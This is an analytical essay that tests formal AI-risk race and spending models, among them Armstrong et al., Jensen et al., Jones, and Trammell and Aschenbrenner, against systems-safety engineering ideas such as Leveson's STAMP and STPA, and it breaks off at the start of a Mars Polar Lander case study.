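# Safety as a property of the whole system or as something bought: judging AI risk models based on spending

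## What it means to buy safety, and what it means for safety to emerge

Formal models of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are small mathematical descriptions of how developers behave and how likely a disaster becomes as a result. Many of them treat safety as something a developer buys by giving up money, staff, computing power or speed. Together these make up the developer's *safety effort*, which a formula called the *risk function* turns into a probability of disaster. In a *spending-based model*, the risk function depends only on safety effort, or on effort and the capability of the AI system. Systems-safety engineers instead hold that safety arises from the way people design, run and oversee a whole system, so the same budget can buy a great deal of safety or almost none. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces their discipline to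 the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s.

A steel pressure vessel is a good example of safety that can be bought. The bursting pressure of a thin-walled cylinder is roughly the strength of the steel times the thickness of the wall, divided by the radius. If the radius is one metre and the steel tears at 400 megapascals, a 10-millimetre wall holds about 4 megapascals, or some forty times atmospheric pressure, and each additional millimetre adds 0.4 megapascals. An engineer can therefore work out what extra strength will cost in steel before building the vessel.

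Suppose a building has two computer-controlled systems, one that prevents floods by turning off the water supply and a sprinkler system that needs that water. *Fundamental Constructs in Programming Languages* (2021) includes this example, which is familiar among programmers. When a fire starts, the sprinklers open, water collects on the floor, and the flood-prevention program closes the main. Both programs have met their specifications, but the building burns. Doubling the money spent on testing each program against its own specification would not change the outcome. Adding a rule that keeps the main open while the sprinklers run would prevent the failure and cost next to nothing.

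### Accidents, hazards, risk, reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has done much to define the field's vocabulary. In her textbook *Engineering a Safer World*, an *accident* is an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss of life, property or anything else people value. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. *Safety* is freedom from accidents. *Reliability* is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, and a *component failure* occurs when a part does not meet its specification. *Safety-III*, her later paper on hospitals, defines safety as freedom from the losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Under that definition, somebody has to decide which losses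 count before anyone can measure safety.

The American military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), defines *risk* as a combination of how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. Models of AI risk usually hold the severity fixed at "disaster", so only the probability varies.

Safety differs from reliability, as two hypothetical level crossings show. At the first, a barrier comes down 20 seconds after a train passes a sensor, as specified, and the mechanism fails once in 100,000 operations. With fifty trains a day, that is about one failure every five and a half years. But the railway has since raised the speed limit, and five expresses a day now reach the road after 15 seconds, before the barrier comes down. This hazard occurs 1,825 times a year even when every part works. If a car is in the way once in 2,000 of those times, the crossing has nearly one collision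 a year. The second crossing is less reliable, because its barrier's motor jams every month, but it is safer, because the barrier is weighted to drop whenever the motor stops. Drivers then have to wait at an empty track, but no train crosses an open road.

The first crossing is reliable but unsafe, while the second is safe even though it is unreliable. Suppose the railway pays to halve the failure rate at the first crossing. This would prevent one failure every eleven years but leave all 1,825 hazards a year in place. Moving the sensor further up the line would remove the hazards.

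The two properties can also conflict, which makes the pressure vessel a less pure case than it looked. A stronger tank ruptures less often, but *Engineering a Safer World* uses it as an example of this conflict because a tank that gives way at a higher pressure can do more damage. The formula for wall thickness gives the vessel's strength, but how much that strength improves safety depends on what the vessel holds, who works beside it and whether a relief valve opens first.

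### What "emergent" means

Engineers call safety an *emergent property*, meaning a property of a whole system that comes from how its parts interact and can't be found by examining any part alone. Prices can be emergent too. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price an out-of-print book on fly genetics. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) recounted that one program set its price at 99.83% of the other seller's, while the other set its price at 127% of the first one's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27% each round. On 18 April the book was listed at $23,698,655.93. Eisen, the biologist who spotted it, records in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that one seller's price fell to $106.23 the next day and the other's soon followed to $134.97. From there, about fifty rounds would have brought the price back to $23 million.

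The price kept growing because of how the two programs interacted. Neither program contained an instruction to raise the price without limit, and one always undercut the other. Yet anyone who saw both rules could have predicted the growth, and either seller could have stopped it by setting a maximum price.

Some readers take emergence to mean more than this. *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, a 2016 post, attributes to Leveson a "strong conception" of it, in which the properties of a whole cannot be reduced to those of its parts. But in her own example, the shape of an apple has no meaning at the level of a single cell, although the cells eventually explain it. The argument about buying safety needs only this weaker conception. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench (roughly, since heat or magnetic interference on site may change it), but no bench test shows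 whether the valve is safe, because that depends on the plant around it.

Engineers can still design for emergent properties. They do this with *safety constraints*, which are limits on the system's behaviour that must hold to prevent accidents. For example, the power must never be on while the access door is open, and the water main must never close while the sprinklers run. The people, rules, software and equipment that enforce these constraints, together with the feedback they rely on, make up the system's *control structure*.

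With hindsight, the flood-prevention program had an incomplete specification, but finding the missing constraints in time is hard. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) shows why with two add-ons for blogging software, one that replaces a weather code in a post and one that replaces a text smiley. Each works alone, but together they mangle the post because the end of the weather code looks like a smiley. The paper acknowledges that anyone who had thought about both add-ons at once would have seen the clash and set an order for them. But the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of add-ons, and twenty add-ons already allow more than a million.

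Another example is an image-captioning system that chained three machine-learning models. The first listed the objects in a picture, the second wrote candidate sentences, and the third picked the best one. For a photograph of a teddy bear, the system's caption put the bear on top of a computer that wasn't there. When researchers replaced the object list with a perfect one, the caption got worse, describing a person who wasn't there either. This is one picture, and a bad caption hurts nobody, but it refutes the general rule that improving a part never makes the whole worse. A developer that pays to improve parts one at a time is relying on something like that rule.

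### Production functions and races

Spending-based models use a tool from economics called a *production function*, a formula that gives the output to expect from given inputs, such as the number of loaves a bakery gets from its bakers and ovens. A production function usually has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. A risk function is a production function whose output is safety. In a made-up example, the first $10 million cuts the chance of disaster from 16% to 8%, the next $10 million cuts it to 4%, and the next to 2%.

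In a *race model*, several developers compete to be first, and each chooses how much effort to put into safety. That effort slows a developer down, so the more careful developer is more likely to lose. Modellers predict what the developers will do by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for every developer, because even if they would all prefer a slow and careful race, each might still do better by hurrying a little.

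Whether hurrying is worthwhile depends on how much risk it adds, which the risk function determines. An error in that function carries over into the equilibrium and any policy advice based on it.

### The question, and three positions on it

Nobody in this dispute thinks money is irrelevant to safety. The preface to *Safety Critical Systems*, a volume of symposium proceedings, assumes that system safety engineering means spending money to make accidents rarer and milder. Leveson's hospital paper gives the example of staff who sometimes connect a tube for medication, oxygen or feeding to the wrong line. Tubes that physically cannot fit the wrong line would end the hazard, but hospitals that use universal connectors do so because the connectors are cheaper and more efficient. Rules and training cost less than new tubes but only reduce the number of mistakes.

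The timing of safety spending also matters. Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in a project's earliest phases, and says that protective equipment added later usually costs more and works less well. Her most expensive example is the Atlas F missile. Within 18 months of the 71 missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos. In one silo, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile and had not considered that crews would also need to lower one. Fixing every problem the investigators found would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole system.

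The dispute is over whether safety effort alone predicts risk well enough for a model's conclusions to hold. Every model leaves things out, sometimes harmlessly. If two developers spend the same on safety and are equally good at design and oversight, a formula based only on spending will correctly give them the same risk. If one is much better organized, the formula will still give them the same risk and be wrong about at least one of them. The omission causes the most trouble when the omitted factor changes with the race. The hurry that shrinks a safety budget may also shorten reviews and discourage people from reporting bad news, and a modeller who sees only the budget will attribute the organization's effects to spending.

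One position is that spending on safety is a fair summary of how safe a system is. This is most plausible where the design is old and well understood. Leveson describes how builders of commercial aircraft give each component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's required failure rate, and she credits the method's success partly to designs that change slowly. There, extra effort goes into known weaknesses, with fairly predictable results. She also reports that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as fly-by-wire controls, which makes the position harder to apply to AI.

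Another view is that spending affects safety only through design and organization. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the most cost-effective methods often make a system simpler, while duplicate parts and add-on protection are among the costliest and least effective. If that is right, a large budget can buy less safety than a small one. However, the ranking is based on Leveson's own earlier textbook, and evidence is needed to show how far it holds outside her examples.

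After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that no amount of spending can make some systems safe. These systems have both *interactive complexity*, the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned and hard-to-see ways, and *tight coupling*, a lack of slack that lets a disturbance spread before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in such systems because each added safeguard makes them more complex. He concluded that people should not build them when an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues accept the two traits but reject his conclusion because, in their view, he considered only one remedy, redundancy (the duplication of parts), and overlooked designs that reduce complexity and coupling. If Perrow is right about advanced AI, models in which risk falls towards zero as effort rises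 are wrong, and the important choice is whether to build it at all.

Anyone judging a spending-based model can start by writing out its risk function and what it assumes. They can then look for accidents in which no part fails, and ask whether added safeguards can add risk and what the organization contributes. Next, they can test the assumption against the historical record, first on NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions and then on industries that measured their safety spending. The results bear on which risk function to choose, what to examine at an AI developer beyond its safety budget, and whether a rule should require spending or structure.

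## Writing out how a model turns spending into risk

Modellers mean different things by safety effort. Some count a share of national income, some count computing power, and the best-known race model counts the lead over rivals that a team gives up by being careful. The same letter can stand for any of these in a formula, so it helps to write the formula out and ask what its input would be inside a real company, how much risk one unit of that input removes, and where the modeller got that figure.

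### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the race model that much later work follows. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams that lose the race can't cause a disaster, so the whole risk function is

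probability of disaster = 1 − s, where s is the winning team's precaution.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The range µ sets how much capability matters compared with precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains it as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions raises a team's score by as much as the gap between the most and least capable possible teams. If µ is 10, it raises the score by only a tenth of that gap, so it seldom changes who wins.

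In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the state of AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose every team has chosen the same precaution level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers cutting its precaution by a small amount ε.

The cut raises the team's score by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. With capabilities spread evenly over a range of µ, the probability of that is about ε/µ, however many rivals there are. The AI would succeed with probability s whoever won, so winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens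 with probability 1/n. Its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Suppose µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, and two teams both start at a safety level of s = 0.9. If one drops to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. That adds 0.009 to its expected utility, while the extra danger subtracts 0.005, so the team is better off. Further cuts help until both teams reach 0.5, where a cut of 0.01 adds 0.005 and subtracts 0.005. The risk of disaster is then 50%. With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so making its own AI more dangerous lowers its expected utility by less. The teams cut down to s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

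Information about capabilities generally makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. But public capabilities can be safer than private ones when µ and e are both low.

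*Racing to the Precipice* bases its policy advice on the formula. It recommends that funders favour technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. It also recommends that teams build trust, which lowers e, and merge where they can, which lowers n. Secrecy about capabilities may help in some races, but it can also make trust harder to build.

The model doesn't include money. A team takes more precaution by giving up some of its score, which decides its place in the race. The variable s is the probability that the AI succeeds, so it measures precaution by its result rather than by anything a team could buy, such as audits or researchers. The only production function is implicit in the score c − s, where each additional percentage point of safety lowers the score by the same amount, for every team and at every level of safety.

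Armstrong and colleagues "simply assume" a definite probability of disaster that rises as teams take fewer precautions. They list refinements they left out, including incomplete knowledge of rivals, different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, uncertainty about safety levels, and a race that unfolds over time. They judge that the simple model is enough to gain useful insights. That seems fair for the direction of their results, which depends mainly on the assumption that precaution slows a team down and makes its AI safer. The figures of 50% and 80% depend on much more, including the assumption that risk falls in a straight line as precaution increases.

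Later modellers have kept that straight line. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries racing to superintelligence, gives the winner a probability s of avoiding catastrophe, with s = 1 representing a moratorium. Others separate the cost of safety from the delay it causes. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer pays a cost and also moves more slowly than an unsafe one, and any setback affects only the unsafe developer that causes it.

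There is some evidence that people behave as race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's previous actions. Such an experiment can test how people react to a given danger, but it can't show how much danger an AI company removes by taking more care.

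### Buying safety with compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy safety in the ordinary sense. Each developer purchases compute at a given price and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safer. They call the conflict between these uses a safety-performance tradeoff, a term they credit to 2021 work by Trager and others. If X is the compute that goes into performance and Y is the compute that goes into safety, then

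performance p = B × X^β

safety s = A × Y^α ÷ p^θ

The constants A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the compute doubles the output. The exponent θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a heavy *safety tax*, the extra cost of a safe system over an equivalent unsafe one.

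The letter s now stands for the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance of safety. Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. If every developer can cause a disaster independently, two developers at 90% leave an 81% chance of no disaster. If only the winner can cause one, the chance is 90%. A developer's probability of winning is its share of total performance.

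Because performance appears in the safety formula, risk can rise even when the safety budget grows. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer that starts at s = 9 quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. Performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, s rises to about 12.7 and the developer's risk falls from 10% to 7%. If θ is 2, s falls to 4.5 and the risk nearly doubles, to 18%.

The paper's first result is that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Above that threshold, a higher price makes developers cut back on performance, which helps safety more than the cut in safety compute harms it. If θ is less than α/β, cheaper compute makes the world safer. A regulator who wants to improve safety through compute prices therefore has to know all three exponents.

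In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can also push the probability of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 100%. A small subsidy may make things worse by intensifying competition. With a huge one, rivals can no longer keep up, and the subsidised developer can afford to use its cheap compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues warn that this result assumes a fixed prize for winning. It also depends on the formula, in which the odds of safety grow without limit as safety compute grows. If some part of the risk didn't respond to compute, no subsidy could bring the probability near 100%.

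Which developer to subsidize depends on how the developers differ. If one is better at producing performance, subsidizing that developer tends to be safer when the safety tax is high, because a secure leader feels less pressure to cut corners. If they differ in how hard they think safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more worried developer is safer when the difference is large. When the difference is small, the subsidy can increase risk, because the less worried rival may respond by cutting corners.

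Jensen and colleagues use compute as the only input to keep the analysis simple and the results easy to interpret. They also argue that compute is key to progress in deep learning, and that firms can adjust their hardware faster than their staff when prices change. Many experiments support their formula for performance. They acknowledge that there is far less research on safety, and they rely on power laws that hold for some AI safety benchmarks. These benchmarks score a model's answers to test questions, which is very different from measuring the odds of a disaster.

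Jensen and colleagues tested each claim by computer at many parameter values because nobody can solve the equations by hand. They call the claims robust observations, not strict mathematical results. The model covers a single period, so developers can't learn from experience or build up technology.

The constant A would have to cover any skill at turning compute into safety, including good design and good oversight. The general formula lets each developer have its own A, but the worried and unworried developers have the same true A and only their beliefs about it differ.

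In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that extra resources can help or harm. They find that more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but raise the risk of catastrophe on one side of a cutoff and lower it on the other.

### Buying safety with national income

Growth economists have instead asked how much a whole society should give up to survive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) while responding to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. He reasons that a similar sacrifice could make sense if AI is at least that dangerous.

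His risk function has three parameters. Without any spending, the probability of extinction is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that. Each full year's worth of GDP that society spends removes a fraction ξ of whatever removable risk is left. After society has spent m years' worth of GDP,

risk = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^m).

In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and the danger comes after ten years. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which makes m = 1.58. This cuts the removable half of the risk to a third of its size, so the total falls from 1% to 0.67%.

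The spending is still worthwhile in the model because American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's GDP per head of about $85,000. Jones counts only people alive today. If he adds a modest concern for future generations, the best share rises to 29.5%.

The answer depends heavily on ξ, the effectiveness of spending. If a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the best share drops to 7.2% and the remaining risk is 0.93%. Jones also derives a rough rule for when to spend nothing. The best budget is zero if the product of ξ, the number of years, and what people would pay to remove the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, is below 1. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget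 would be zero.

Jones has no data from which to estimate ξ. For his main simulations he draws it evenly between 0 and 0.99, and he draws the other uncertain parameters from wide ranges. Across 10 million runs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and exactly zero in 33.1%, so the average combines many runs in which spending works well with a third in which the best choice is to spend nothing. Jones writes in his abstract that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified "depending on the effectiveness of such investment", and he told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

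Jones also leaves out competition. A single representative person decides for everyone, so no company gains by hurrying. He says that the laboratories' actions almost certainly cause large harms to others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He leaves policy choices, such as a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, to future work.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, follow society over centuries instead of a decade. Aschenbrenner published an earlier version alone in 2020. Technology grows at a steady rate, and at every moment a planner decides what share x of the possible consumption people may enjoy. The rest is the price of safety. The *hazard rate*, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, is

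hazard rate = constant × technology^α × x^β

with new values of α and β. In their illustration α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the technology level then doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and giving up a tenth of consumption lowers it by 19%. Giving up half lowers it by three quarters.

In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, and the hazard grows with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up a growing share of consumption for safety. Under the best policy, the hazard therefore rises and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Whether the hazard falls fast enough to give civilization a chance of lasting forever depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. With their illustrative numbers, the hazard peaks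 about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%.

They conclude that faster growth typically lowers total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and reaches the wealthy, careful stage sooner. In the illustration, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That conclusion depends on β being greater than α. If it is, a society can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. Otherwise, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. This second case is the closest the model comes to Perrow's position that no amount of spending can make some systems safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rule it out by assumption, reasoning that the speed of growth couldn't affect survival there.

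Trammell and Aschenbrenner also limit their result for faster growth to a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard, and they give an example in which speeding up technology alone lowers the chance of survival to zero. If the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than having them, the effect of acceleration is ambiguous. They also call it potentially unappealing that their planner makes no sacrifice while the hazard is rising. The rewritten version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), claims that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

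In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter on the early draft argued that the fear of losing to a rival can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection applies to every model with a single planner. In the formula, wealth makes people careful because they face no rivals.

The hazard also depends only on today's technology and today's sacrifice, so a society that had neglected safety for a century would be exactly as safe, once it started making the right sacrifice, as one that had always been careful. This may be unrealistic, since a safety department is hard to build from nothing.

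### Safety that takes time

Two models from 2026 drop some of these assumptions. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI companies divide their compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects all later systems. The hazard comes partly from a system's level of capability and partly from how fast capability advances, and the stock of knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

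The same safety budget then leads to very different risks. With 5% of compute going to safety, three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule makes them all slow down to the pace that suits them jointly, with the same 5% going to safety, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. The risk is lower because they have more safety knowledge by the time they build the most dangerous systems.

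Gan also models a rule that every company must put 25% of its compute into safety, which lowers the risk under racing only from 75% to 53.6%. This is partly because of diminishing returns, as five times the safety compute makes knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. The companies also take compute away from customers and race faster, raising the research share from 50% to 75%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed.

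These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning happens without any dedicated compute. He also fixes the safety share instead of letting companies choose it. Serving customers brings no reward in his model, so a company free to choose would move all its customer compute into safety, which real companies don't do.

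In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose only how fast to advance and can't buy safety. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a steady pace that neither firm controls. The hazard is zero as long as the leading firm's capability stays below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms are in danger, and the hazard grows with the leader's distance above the threshold. The hazard may also jump when the leader crosses it.

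Greater danger can make these firms more careful. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At an intermediate hazard, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at a high hazard only restraint is. Faster progress in safety also favours restraint, though even very fast progress doesn't remove the racing equilibrium. If firms can hide their newest systems for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency about internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities raises the risk. The two papers use different formulas and address different questions about what rivals can observe, so neither refutes the other.

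### How precaution becomes a budget

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, competition makes teams take fewer precautions. The model has no formula for how spending affects risk, so it can't show that bigger safety budgets would solve the problem. Readers can easily reach that conclusion by restating the result as "competition makes teams spend less on safety," which the model doesn't show either.

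*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would divert time and resources from safety research, and then that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. It correctly cites the race model for the second claim, but a reader who remembers the passage as a single claim will credit the model with a finding about resources.

Suppose a government starts from the 50% risk for two teams and doubles each team's safety budget. In the race model, the effect on risk depends on how the money changes the teams' speed. The teams might use it to make precautions slow them down less, for example by automating tests that used to hold up each release. If total safety then reduces a team's lead by half as much as before, µ doubles from 1 to 2 and the risk falls from 50% to zero. If the teams instead spend the same amount on more reviewers, whose work slows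 each release as much as before for the same gain in safety, µ stays at 1. The risk then stays at 50%, because a team that became more careful would lose some of its lead and cut safety to regain it.

Results about what society should be willing to pay cause a similar confusion. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarizes Jones's paper in a forum post titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, meaning that funding is more than a thousand times too low. Jones does think the world is very likely underinvesting. But his optimal share of GDP is right only if spending reduces risk as effectively as he assumes, and in a third of his simulations the optimal amount is zero. The title omits both qualifications.

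Subtracting current safety budgets from the models' optimal sacrifices is also flawed because the sacrifices include forgone output and consumption as well as money spent. When Jones says the United States "spent" 4% of GDP on Covid-19, he means economic activity that didn't take place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise count bans on risky production methods as sacrifices for safety, along with money for services such as pandemic detection. They mention an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, and say it is probably far too low for their purposes because it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation.

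A willingness to pay doesn't show what the payment would achieve, either. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even at the low probabilities of doom that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety research is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment makes the good outcome certain, so it gives the most that safety could be worth and doesn't test whether research can deliver it.

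The result on growth has also been repeated without its conditions. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, subtitled "the solution to AI risk", discusses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, but their result covers a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard. They say that nothing can be concluded from it about unbalanced acceleration, which would include speeding up AI on its own.

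### What each model assumes

Five assumptions make a risk function simple: risk depends on only one input; more effort always lowers risk; risk falls smoothly as effort rises, without thresholds or jumps; the danger from a developer's system depends only on that developer's own effort; and earlier effort and haste do not affect current risk. In the table, "yes" means that the model makes the assumption.

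| Model | One input | More effort always lowers risk | Smooth | Only own effort counts | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, precaution | Yes | Yes, a straight line | Yes, the winner's | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | No, compute for safety and for performance | Only at a fixed level of performance | Yes | Yes, for each developer's own odds | Yes |
| Jones | Yes, spending | Yes, down to a floor | Yes | One decision-maker | Yes, a single period |
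| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | No, technology and consumption given up | Yes, at a fixed level of technology | Yes | One decision-maker | Yes |
| Gan | No, capability, speed and safety knowledge | Yes, at a fixed speed | Yes | Yes, for each company's own system | No, knowledge builds up |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No, the leader's distance above a threshold | Firms can't buy safety, but slowing down never raises risk | Not always, risk may jump at the threshold | No, the leader endangers both | No, past speed sets today's distance |

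## Checking for accidents in which no part fails

None of the six models separates effort spent on a system's parts from effort spent on how the parts work together. This omission matters little if accidents happen only because parts fail. But if a system can suffer a loss while every part works as specified, spending on better parts doesn't address that risk.

Accidents in which no part fails do happen. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front of him and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software switched to a missile in a better position, which was live. Apparently nobody had known that the software could do this. In another example, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches on its wheels didn't register its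 weight. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers shut, as it should for a plane in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to open and raised the engine power to stop sooner, but the plane sped up and hit a highway embankment.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and fragments injure someone nearby. An engineer can break this chain with thicker steel or a barrier, and can estimate how likely each event is. A spending-based model suits accidents of this kind.

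Leveson's alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats an accident as a loss of control in which the people and equipment responsible for a safety constraint did not enforce it. A broken part is one of several possible reasons.

The control structure that enforces the constraints has several levels. A regulator sets rules for an airline, the airline's managers set procedures for pilots, the pilots give commands to the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. Feedback returns up the levels as sensor readings, pilots' reports and inspection results. In Leveson's slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, the means of control include insurance, law and workplace culture as well as machinery.

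Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on information about the state of the thing it controls. Leveson calls this information the controller's *process model*. A pilot's process model consists of beliefs, and a program's consists of stored values. A thermostat's is a single number, the room temperature. A thermostat mounted in a cold draught will keep heating a warm room even though its sensor and the boiler both work.

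Control can become unsafe in four ways, which the wheel brakes of an airliner illustrate:

- A controller doesn't give a command that safety requires, such as braking after touchdown.
- A controller gives an unsafe command, such as braking during take-off.
- A controller gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as braking before the wheels have touched the runway.
- A command stops too soon or lasts too long, as when the brakes release while the plane is still moving fast.

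Any of these can result from a wrong process model, a faulty rule for choosing commands, a delayed signal, or two controllers that issue conflicting commands.

### The four steps of the analysis

Leveson turned STAMP into a method for finding hazards, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Her slides describe its use on an American missile-defence system shortly before that system was deployed.

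Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and decide where the system ends and its environment begins. For the missile-defence system, the hazard was an inadvertent launch. They then draw the control structure, which here included the operators, the radar, a fire control computer, the launch station and the interceptor missile, along with the commands and feedback that pass between them.

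In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask whether any of the four kinds of unsafe control could cause the hazard. One command is "fire enable", which the fire control computer sends to the launch station. Sending it when there is no threat can cause an inadvertent launch. Withholding it can't, although that would matter a great deal if the hazard were a missed attack. Order matters too. The computer might send "fire enable", discover that the target was spurious and send "fire disable". The two commands travel by separate paths, so "fire disable" could arrive first and leave the launcher enabled.

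Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command. The designers intended the computer to send "fire enable" only when an operator had given permission and the system was tracking at least one active target. The software could mark a target inactive after a period without radar contact, after its predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. But an operator could switch off all three options. An old target would then stay active, and a permission entered by mistake would enable a launch when no real target was present.

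No part has to break in that scenario. A rule that always retires old targets would prevent it, but testing the radar or the launcher for longer wouldn't.

### How Mars Polar Lander was probably lost

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a Special Review Board to investigate. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to software that shut down the descent engines too early.

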